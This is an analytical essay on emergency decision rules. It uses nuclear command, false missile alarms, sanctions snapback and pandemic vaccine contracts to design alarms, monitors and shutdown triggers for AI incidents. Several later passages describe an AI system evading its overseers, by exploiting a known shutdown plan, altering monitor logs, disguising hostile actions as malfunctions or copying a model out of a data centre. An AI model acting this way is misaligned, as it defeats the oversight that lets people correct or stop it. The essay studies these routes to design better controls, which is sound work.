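A few missiles could destroy the entire British government, so Britain has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines. A commander opens his letter only if he has established that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government and that he can't reach anyone with authority over him. The prime minister is widely reported to choose between telling him to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or put himself under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

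These letters of last resort separate the decision from the crisis almost completely. The prime minister can take days to write them, and the commander has no reason to hurry, because nobody can find his submarine. Because the letters are secret, an enemy has to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has ruled it out. But the prime minister has to write them without knowing who will attack, why, or whether anything will be left in Britain to protect.

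The Soviet Union brought its own solution, Perimeter, into service in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the military leadership, the decision to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had also considered a version that would launch without any officers.

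Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, believed that it made war less likely, even though it sounds like the most reckless of these systems. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they were dead could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is a good argument as long as the sensors work and the officers are careful. It would have been stronger if the Soviet Union had told the United States about the system, since a secret means of retaliation can't deter an attack. In 2011, the head of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still in service.

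### What the prepared options gained and cost

Without prepared options, a president could make little use of the authority to launch nuclear weapons during a fast attack, because nobody can choose targets, match weapons to them and check that the plan is legal in six minutes. A president who couldn't act in time would also have a stronger reason to delegate the decision to generals, as Eisenhower did. The black book, along with better communications, therefore probably helped to keep the decision in civilian hands.

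Defenders also say that prompt options deter an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that having both prompt and delayed options gives the president flexibility, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but it is hard to know how much speed contributed to this, since American submarines could also have retaliated after a Soviet attack.

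The main drawback is that presidents choose from options that other people have planned. Carter complained that the original black book was too dense for a quick decision, and planners reduced it to a simpler set of options, which a military aide to President Clinton compared to a breakfast menu at the restaurant chain Denny's. The simpler set saves time but hides the assumptions behind each option, and a president with six minutes is unlikely to ask why a particular city is on the list.

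The procedure can also push a president towards launching, which Blair calls "jamming". Official policy was that the United States could absorb the first wave of an attack and then respond, but General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that the military never accepted this in practice. The system it built pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Blair adds that in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, the conference meant for consultation often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

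Blair's strongest evidence is about the deadline. A president with the same black book but a week to choose could question the assumptions, call in the missing advisers and ask for an option that wasn't in the book.

### Lengthening the window

In a 1978 study of launch under attack, Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

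The alternative is to have weapons that an attack can't destroy. American missile submarines can stay hidden and wait months for orders. Their missiles take longer to launch than those in silos, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but there is much less need to hurry. Blair would therefore scrap the silo missiles and the option to launch on warning. He would spend the money first on command systems that could survive an attack and on getting the president quickly to a safe place. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) also recommends giving up the first use of nuclear weapons.

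The decision time for retaliation would no longer have to fit into 15 or 30 minutes, because the window would last as long as the submarines and the command system survived, which might be weeks. Britain has already gone some way in this direction. Since 1998, it has normally kept its missiles at several days' notice to fire.

A country that gave up its other missiles and relied on submarines would be vulnerable if a rival found a way to track them. After an attack, submarines would also need a surviving leader to give orders and working equipment to transmit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that US nuclear command relies on 250 systems, so making it able to survive an attack is a large and expensive job. George W. Bush and Barack Obama expressed concern about keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, but neither changed the policy as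 president.

### Human control of launch

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for a human to act in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

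The Lima statement is short, has no means of verification, and covers only the final decision. A government could honour it and still use AI to interpret satellite data, rank the options or draft the briefing. A president who has six minutes and sees only what the AI has selected would have only limited control. This could be better or worse than the present arrangement, depending on whether the AI makes fewer mistakes than the crews it helps and whether it leaves the president more time to think.

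### How far the comparison with AI holds

Someone preparing for an AI emergency could copy much from nuclear command. Whereas Services Australia had an inbox that staff checked once a day, Strategic Command has trained people on duty at all hours, options that lawyers have already checked, a quick way to prove that an order is genuine, and backup command centres.

But missiles are a known threat. Satellites can detect their heat, and after decades of study officers know roughly where the missiles will land. OpenAI, by contrast, took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

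The effects of the response are less certain too. Nuclear planners know what their weapons do, whereas officials who shut down an AI company's systems might be disabling its defence against a theft. Nuclear retaliation is also useful mainly as a threat that deters attack. A plan to cut off a runaway AI system may deter a government or a thief, but it can't deter an accident, and nobody knows whether it would deter an AI system that was working against its overseers. Such a system might instead use what it knew of the plan to get around it.

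The submarine solution also works poorly for AI. Submarines let a country retaliate even a week after an attack, but they don't save the cities that the first missiles hit. Most AI emergency measures are meant to prevent harm, so gaining more time to decide requires slowing the harm itself, for instance by keeping experimental agents off the internet or making a model's files too large to copy out quickly.

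The AI case is easier in one respect, because an engineer can restart a halted test but nobody can recall a missile. The danger that led presidents to take nuclear authority back from their commanders is therefore a weak reason to stop a junior engineer from halting a test. It is still a strong reason not to let her shut down a country's data centres.

Eisenhower's graded permissions could be a useful model for an AI company. The engineer on duty could stop any internal test without asking. Before cutting off a service that customers use, she would have to try to reach a senior manager, and could act alone only if nobody answered within, say, ten minutes. Her authority would end once she reached a manager. Only a named executive or official could authorize shutting down anything that other companies or the public depended on, such as a hospital's AI system. The company would have to review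 these permissions whenever its systems changed, to avoid the equivalent of the 1968 orders to attack China for something the Soviet Union had done.

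## Estimating how often the alarm will be false

An engineer who may halt a test without asking permission will sometimes halt it when there is no danger. How often this happens depends on how good her alarm is and how rare the danger is. If the danger is rare, even a good alarm will usually be wrong when it goes off.

Suppose an agency checks once a week for signs that an AI company has lost control of a system (all the figures in this example are illustrative). When nothing is wrong, a check still raises an alarm 1% of the time. The chance of a real loss of control is 2% a year, and the checks would catch 90% of such events. In an average year, the agency can expect:

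- false alarms: 52 × 0.01 = 0.52
- true alarms: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real as the true alarms divided by all the alarms.

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.52) ≈ 3%

The agency will get a false alarm about every two years and a true one about every 56 years, so an alarm is 97% likely to be false. An official who hears "1% false-alarm rate" may assume that it is 99% likely to be real.

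The agency still has reason to take the alarm seriously, because it raises the estimated chance of a real event that week from about 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 30. With 29 false alarms for every true one, a response is worth making every time only if it prevents at least 29 times as much harm in a real event as it causes in a false alarm. Pausing an internal test could easily meet that condition, but shutting down a country's data centres might not.

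### A second sensor

The agency could add a second, equally good sensor and act only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of checks. The table shows the effect of this and other rules.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Share of real events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.52 | 3% | 90% |
| Both must agree, independent | 0.0052 | 76% | 81% |
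| Both must agree, a tenth of false alarms have a shared cause | 0.056 | 22% | 81% |
| Either is enough, independent | 1.03 | 2% | 99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes the alarm far more believable, but the agency misses 19% of real events instead of 10%. If the first sensor raises an alarm and the second does not, the chance of a real event falls from 3% to about 0.3%.

The third row shows how much this depends on the sensors being independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Sensors that share a power supply, a computer or a source of data aren't independent. If only one false alarm in ten comes from something that affects both sensors, double false alarms become about eleven times as common. Two AI monitors that read the same activity logs would have this problem, and so might two monitors built on the same model, because they could misclassify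 the same behaviour in the same way.

### American false alarms, 1979–80

Nuclear early warning is the best-documented case of people watching for a very rare event under time pressure. The American system checked data from heat-sensing satellites against data from ground radar. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command, combined the data and sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

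*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess signals between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The causes were a falling piece of rocket, test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

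Test data caused the false alarm of 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, which could have started landing within minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. But officers outside NORAD could also see data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. In a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the attack false in under six minutes.

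Accounts differ on how far the response went. Brown reported that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that bomber crews went to their planes.

The attack shown on the screens came from software that NORAD was testing on the computers it used for real warnings. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012). *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that the government installed a separate test facility for $16 million after the alarm.

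The faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, was in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly checked that the lines were open by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Officers soon doubted the warning, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screen showed no attack, because its data came by another route.

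The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the prepared procedure, this required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

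NORAD installed a software change to catch any repeat. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again. The new software missed it, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and eventually told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski, who could have urged the president to retaliate, was about to call him when he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing. Many writers date the call to 1979, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits a fault that turned zeros into twos.

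### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that a missile had taken off from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, followed by four more. The warning system automatically alerted the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, had about 10 minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

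His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars later showed nothing, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains, but they could not have seen the missiles until minutes after launch. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

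Whether Petrov prevented a war is less certain. *Stanislav Petrov*, an encyclopaedia article, cites Russia's mission to the United Nations, which says retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. But the false alarm came at a dangerous time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Tension makes a real attack more likely, so officers are right to take warnings more seriously, but they can easily trust them too much. If the yearly chance of a real event in the agency's example rose from 2% to 20%, about three quarters of its alarms would still be false.

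Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm, that nobody starts a war with five missiles, would have been less reassuring in 1995. On 25 January that year, a Russian radar detected a single large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It resembled an American submarine missile, and Russian planners had long feared that a larger attack might begin with one missile exploding high above Russia to blind its radars. A missile from those waters could reach Moscow in about 10 minutes.

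Scientists had in fact launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes, until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. It isn't clear how seriously Yeltsin or his generals considered retaliating.

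A working satellite network could have helped by showing that no missiles were leaving the United States. But five years later, Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's early-warning satellites and radars were breaking down. That kind of breakdown leaves a country without a second sensor and much less able to dismiss a false alarm.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8.07 am on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency management agency had been running a drill, in which a supervisor played a recorded warning that included the word "exercise" several times but also the sentence "this is not a drill". According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, one employee mistook the drill for a real attack. He chose the live alert from a menu and confirmed his choice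 when the software prompted him.

The governor learned within about two minutes that there was no missile. The agency cancelled the alert at 8.12, which stopped it from going to more phones, but sent no correction to people who had already received it. Staff had no ready-made message for a false alarm, as they did for an attack, and they lost time working out whether they could use the same system to send a correction. By the time they sent it at 8.45, people had waited almost twice the 20 minutes or so that a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive.

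The agency had planned how to send an alert but not how to withdraw one. A confirmation prompt did not help, because the man who made the mistake was also the one who answered it. A second person might have stopped him, and Hawaii afterwards required two people to send an alert. A company that can halt a customer service within minutes could prepare for a false alarm by deciding beforehand who can restart the service, on what evidence, and what to tell customers.

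### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the system as a whole had "worked properly", because people recognised the computer's mistake and prevented any irrevocable action. They thought it was prudent to send the bomber crews to their planes, since aircraft have only a few minutes to escape an attack and starting the engines does not commit the crews to a mission. Brown had concluded much the same about November 1979. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War* uses the senators' findings to defend keeping land-based missiles.

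The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues that safeguards make a system more complicated, so an extra safeguard can cause failures that the system's designers did not foresee. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this argument well. NORAD was testing software to improve the warning system, and it sent the line-check message to make sure that a warning would get through.

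Sagan also found that two unrelated events coincided during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon. A similar coincidence could have happened in 1980, when the Soviet training launch that alarmed NORAD came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Sagan's argument, a simultaneous Soviet test or a serious political crisis could have led officials to launch the bombers or do something worse.

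The two sides disagree more about how much protection remained than about what happened. Hart and Goldwater's best evidence is that the same check worked in both years: officers could compare the computer's output with sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Sagan's best evidence is that NORAD did not know what it was sending to other command posts until engineers installed a screen to display it after the 1980 alarms. Neither side can show what would have happened if a sensor had also been wrong.

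Counting successes doesn't settle this. GAO counted the alarm of 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes it as staying below that level. Even if officers handled all five serious alarms correctly, their true failure rate could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The 147 possible threats are a larger sample, but most never came close to a decision about weapons.

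Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so people who can look back at the record will tend to find that the safeguards held, whether the system was safe or lucky. The record still has some value, because many people could have survived a single mistaken launch and documented it. The failures along the way are more useful than survival itself, because survivors would know about them whether the system was safe or lucky. For example, a designer can learn a lot from the first software fix failing within three days.

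Secrecy also distorts the count. Before June 1980, nobody kept records of alarms caused by computer or communications faults, though NORAD thought there might be two or three a year. A third false alert in that period, a six-second display on 28 May, did not become public until decades later. In 1985 GAO found that false events had continued despite the repairs.

### Ignoring a true alarm

Brown also worried about the opposite mistake, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the stray data so well could have recognised a real attack if one had followed.

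Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms that are often false. In an experiment published in 1995 by the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If people treated the agency's single sensor this way, they would respond to about 3% of its alarms, the share that are true. They would ignore nearly all the false alarms, but they would also miss about 97% of real events, even though the sensor detects 90% of them.

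Hospitals have the same problem, known as alarm fatigue. Their monitors sound so often that nurses may turn them down or stop reacting. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the alert of June 2026 shows how reasonable it can seem to dismiss a true warning, though it wasn't necessarily a case of alarm fatigue.

Making the first response so easy that nobody minds carrying it out for a false alarm, as with the bomber crews who started their engines and then turned them off, would work better than telling people to be more vigilant, which is unlikely to help for long. The agency could also report what caused each alarm, so that staff could tell a known fault from an unexplained signal. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the agency would miss more real events.

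A true alarm can also trigger too large a response. The 2009 influenza pandemic was real but mostly mild, and it activated vaccine contracts that some governments later regretted.

### Setting off or silencing the alarm on purpose

The arithmetic so far assumes that false alarms happen by chance, but someone may cause them. In the months before October 1973, Egypt repeatedly moved troops towards the Suez Canal for exercises. That spring, Israel called up some reserves at considerable cost, but no attack came. By the time Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, each exercise had made the next warning less credible, and Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely until the morning of the attack.

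An adversary may also fake an alarm to trigger the response. If a company uses its own AI systems to protect its models from theft, thieves have a good reason to set off a loss-of-control alarm that will shut those systems down. A company might likewise fake evidence against a competitor. One faked alarm a year that fooled both sensors would reduce the share of alarms that are real in the agency's two-sensor system from 76% to under 2%.

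Silencing an alarm may be easier than causing a false one. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it attacked the machines. An AI system working against its overseers might alter the logs its monitors read. If an alarm requires two sensors to agree, an attacker can prevent it by disabling one. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the attacker has to disable both to prevent it, but can cause a false alarm by fooling one.

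The agency could use the two rules for different responses. An alarm from one sensor, or the unexplained loss of a sensor, would be enough for the agency to pause a test and send someone to look. A shutdown affecting the public would require alarms from both sensors, at least one of which should be beyond the reach of the company's systems. For instance, a meter that the electricity supplier reads could reveal a large computing job missing from the company's logs, although it would miss an AI agent using very little power.

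## Automatic action or human confirmation

At three in the morning, monitoring software at an AI company raises an alarm because an agent seems to be copying a model to outside computers. Cutting the data centre's connection would stop the copying, but it would also cut off the company's customers. The software rings the duty manager, who doesn't answer. Whether the copying continues depends on whether the company wrote its trigger to cut the connection without human confirmation.

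### What silence means

The company could have chosen any of five designs.

| Design | What the alarm does | If the manager never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Cuts the connection at once | The connection stays down until someone restores it |
| Automatic unless vetoed | Starts a ten-minute countdown, which the manager can cancel | The connection goes down after ten minutes |
| Automatic but temporary | Cuts the connection for two hours, which the manager can extend | The connection comes back after two hours |
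| Human decision by a deadline | Gives the manager ten minutes to decide | The default in the rule applies; without one, the copying continues |
| Human decision, no deadline | Asks the manager to decide | The copying continues |

A deadline does little without a default action for when it is missed. The manager may get into trouble for missing it, but the agent keeps copying. If the default is to cut the connection, the manager has until the deadline to veto the cut.

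Someone may also stop the manager from responding on purpose. If the company needs her approval to cut the connection, a thief who blocks her phone can keep the connection open. If the cut is temporary, he only has to block her phone for two hours. Under the veto design, blocking her phone guarantees that the connection is cut, which doesn't help a thief but might help a competitor.

### When automatic action costs less

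The choice between full automation and a human decision depends on how much harm would come from missing a real event and from acting on a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real and *L* the loss if a real event goes unanswered. Let *m* be the chance that human confirmation comes too late or that the person wrongly refuses. Let *C* be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *e* the chance that a person catches the false alarm in time. Assume that a timely response prevents all of *L*, and ignore any harm the response itself does in a real event.

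An automatic response then costs something only when the alarm is false:

(1 − *p*) × *C*

With human confirmation, the expected cost includes real events that get no timely response and false alarms that nobody catches:

*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*) × *C*

Automatic action is cheaper when

*p* × *m* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *e* × *C*

The left side is what people lose by waiting for confirmation when the event is real, and the right side is what they save by catching false alarms.

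Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real (all the figures here are illustrative). If a person must confirm the response, the decision has a 30% chance of coming too late, and an official who decides in time has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. A real event therefore has a 37% chance (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) of going unanswered. If an unanswered event does 1,000 units of harm, requiring confirmation adds an expected 37 units per alarm (0.1 × 0.37 × 1,000). Confirmation also prevents some harm, because officials catch 80% of false alarms. If acting on a false alarm does 20 units of harm, confirmation prevents an expected 14.4 units per alarm (0.9 × 0.8 × 20), and the response should be automatic. If it does 100 units, confirmation prevents 72, and a person should decide. The two designs are equally good at about 51 units.

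The reliability of the alarm matters as much as the cost of the response. With the same figures, automating the cheap response makes sense once an alarm is more than 4% likely to be real, and the expensive one above 18%. The agency in the previous section had a single sensor whose alarms were real 3% of the time, too low to automate either response. When it required two sensors to agree, and a tenth of the false alarms had a shared cause, the figure rose to 22%, high enough to automate both.

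A temporary automatic response can be even better. Suppose a short hold causes a loss of 10 in a false alarm, prevents the loss from a real event while it lasts, and always lasts long enough for officials to decide. Suppose also that officials still wrongly refuse to continue it in 10% of real events.

| Design | Expected cost if a false response costs 20 | Expected cost if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
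| Fully automatic | 18 | 90 |
| Human decision first | 40.6 | 55 |
| Automatic hold, then human decision | 20.8 | 35.2 |

The hold is by far the best design for the expensive response because it keeps officials from deciding too late. For the cheap response, it is slightly worse than full automation because officials sometimes lift it during a real event.

The formula becomes less useful when *L* is enormous. If someone enters human extinction as the loss, the left side exceeds the right for almost any alarm, and the formula favors automating even very destructive responses. The answer then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well, and on leaving out the chance that the response itself causes a catastrophe.

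### Sanctions that returned by default

The best-known recent "automatic unless" rule comes from diplomacy. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran broke the agreement, the Security Council would normally have needed a new resolution to punish it, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

The negotiators avoided this problem by reversing the vote. Under the procedure, known as snapback, any participant in the agreement could notify the council of "significant non-performance". The council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief, and if it didn't adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block their return.

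Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, with little time left before the mechanism was due to expire in October (Axios, *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran*, 2025). On 19 September, South Korea, which held the council's presidency that month, put the resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (Massoud, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, 2025). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

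A week later, the council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at 8 pm on 27 September. They included an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile development, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear-related technology.

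Only part of this process was automatic. Three governments had to decide that Iran had broken the agreement and choose to act. The rule replaced the authorisation stage, where the Security Council often deadlocks.

The 30 days also gave the two sides time to bargain. According to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three European governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran committed to resuming talks with the United States, meeting its inspection obligations and dealing with its highly enriched uranium. The governments later complained that Iran had not engaged seriously, while Iran's foreign minister said it had made good proposals. After the sanctions returned, Iran planned to suspend an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors. The procedure worked as its designers intended, but it may have left outsiders knowing less about Iran's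 nuclear programme.

An automatic rule also depends on people accepting that it was validly triggered. In August 2020 the United States tried to start snapback, two years after leaving the agreement. Nearly all the other council members objected that the United States no longer had the right, and the council never held the vote. The meeting record in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* shows that Russia disputed the legal basis again in 2025. A government that considers sanctions invalid is unlikely to enforce them vigorously.

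Countries that agreed on limits for AI development could copy the reversed vote. If any member reported a serious breach, stricter limits would apply unless the members voted against them. This would prevent one country from protecting a violator with a veto, but it would also let one country slow down a rival with a false accusation. Thirty days would probably also be too long. As with MacAskill's convention, starting with a short automatic pause and voting during it would suit a takeoff better.

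### A declaration that activated contracts

The governments that prepared for pandemic influenza in the 2000s were mainly worried about bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. Some signed advance agreements with vaccine manufacturers so they would not have to wait in line or negotiate during a pandemic. Some of these contracts required manufacturers to switch to pandemic vaccine, according to *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1*. Several health authorities had agreements with Baxter that let them place orders once a pandemic was declared, as Clinical Trials Arena reported at the time. In both cases, the signal to act came from WHO.

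In April 2009, laboratories identified a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, in patients from Mexico and the United States. WHO raised its pandemic alert to Phase 4 on 27 April and Phase 5 on 29 April. On 5 June its emergency committee decided to stay at Phase 5, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). On 11 June the committee unanimously advised moving to Phase 6, the highest level, which activated some of the contracts.

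Phase 6 depended on how widely the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. On the evening of the declaration, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, said she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least at first, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms.

Britain had planned to buy up to 132 million doses of swine flu vaccine, enough to give everyone two, and it ordered the full amount from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline. Most people turned out to need only one dose. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* recounts that Britain's chief medical officer had warned that as many as 65,000 people could die. By March 2010 Britain had recorded 457 deaths. England had given about 4.9 million doses to people in priority groups and still had more than 20 million in storage.

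A true alarm can still trigger too large a response, so *p* in the cost formula has to be the probability both that an event is happening and that the prepared response suits it. Someone who considered only whether a pandemic had begun would have set *p* close to 1 in June 2009 and concluded that the contracts should run automatically.

A human check in June probably would not have helped much. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of its handling of the pandemic, found that the severity remained very uncertain until well after governments had to order vaccine. Some of the early evidence was alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Manufacturers needed about five months to deliver the first doses. According to the National Academies, the vaccine reached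 the United States and Hong Kong at the peak of the main wave, largely too late to protect people. A government that had waited for better evidence would have received its vaccine even later.

A second decision in the autumn would have been more useful. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* quotes the official British review, which criticised the lack of break clauses in both advance agreements. Such clauses would have let the government cancel later deliveries once it knew it needed less vaccine. Williams reports in *Public Finance* that the government did use a break clause with Baxter, perhaps one that officials added after the original agreement, but could not do so with GSK. Manufacturers would probably charge more for a contract that the buyer can cancel, but the extra cost might be small compared with that of 20 million unused doses.

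The contracts were only partly responsible for the surplus. Britain had a good deal of flexibility over how much to buy, according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*, but still ordered enough for the worst case. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review, describes a tendency to assume the worst when information is missing. Several people told Hine that it had been hard to switch from a plan for a more severe pandemic to a more proportionate response. The HPA, Britain's public health agency at the time, noted that nobody had developed triggers for stopping actions. Hine nevertheless judged the response proportionate and effective overall, and the vaccine plans good value given what officials knew.

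The automatic link also put pressure on WHO, which critics accused of declaring Phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers. The outside committee found no evidence of this and noted that WHO had delayed the declaration until the spread was undeniable. But WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret, and it did not disclose until August 2010 that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. A panel whose finding would automatically halt billions of dollars of AI research could expect similar accusations from both sides. Publishing its members' names and interests before any emergency would help, although companies would then know whom to lobby.

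### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher assigns automatic circuit breakers to accidents and authorised escalation to hostile AI systems because the two kinds of danger react differently to a shutdown. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow. The danger then comes from speed and close connections between the systems, so disconnecting them stops it, and people can reset the breakers quickly.

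An adversary may expect a particular shutdown and prepare for it, so Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior people authorising each step. They keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause.

| Class | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast AI systems can act | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
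| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher generally opposes triggering Class 2 measures automatically because a false alarm would do so much harm. Shutting down the power supply could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He wants approval at the highest political level and very high confidence that the threat is real. His rule of thumb is that these measures should be used only when the damage from the incident is at least comparable to the damage from the response.

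The cost formula supports his caution. If a false Class 2 shutdown would do as much harm as the event it was meant to stop, *C* equals *L*. With the earlier values for *m* and *e*, automatic action would then do less expected harm only if an alarm were at least 68% likely to be real. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that likelihood for an event that has never happened.

He allows an exception for incidents that have already damaged people's ability to carry out a shutdown, when automatic measures with extreme thresholds may be useful. He also suggests that the people who control infrastructure may need instructions to act if nobody can reach them. In the formula, *m* is then close to 1, because confirmation would almost certainly fail. This role resembles that of the officers in the Soviet Perimeter system and has a similar weakness, since people would have to distinguish a communications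 failure from an attack when communications were at their worst.

His case for circuit breakers is strong for the smaller classes. Companies could install them now with little political difficulty. He recommends that a broken or compromised breaker disconnect the system by default.

### Accident or adversary

The scheme works only if someone can tell in time which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising the difference is very important and that his framework doesn't explain how.

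It may be very difficult to tell an accident from a hostile action. In one accidental scenario, AI systems deeply embedded in infrastructure begin to coordinate in ways that look hostile, although no system intends any harm. People are also likely to mistake a hostile action for an accident. An adversarial system that knew about the scheme would have a reason to make its actions look like a malfunction, because people reset circuit breakers quickly after one.

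The Hugging Face breach suggests how long a diagnosis can take. More than a month after OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' messages, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the messages. A company that had to establish whether its agents were malfunctioning or working against it before acting would probably have spent all three days before the break-in trying to find out.

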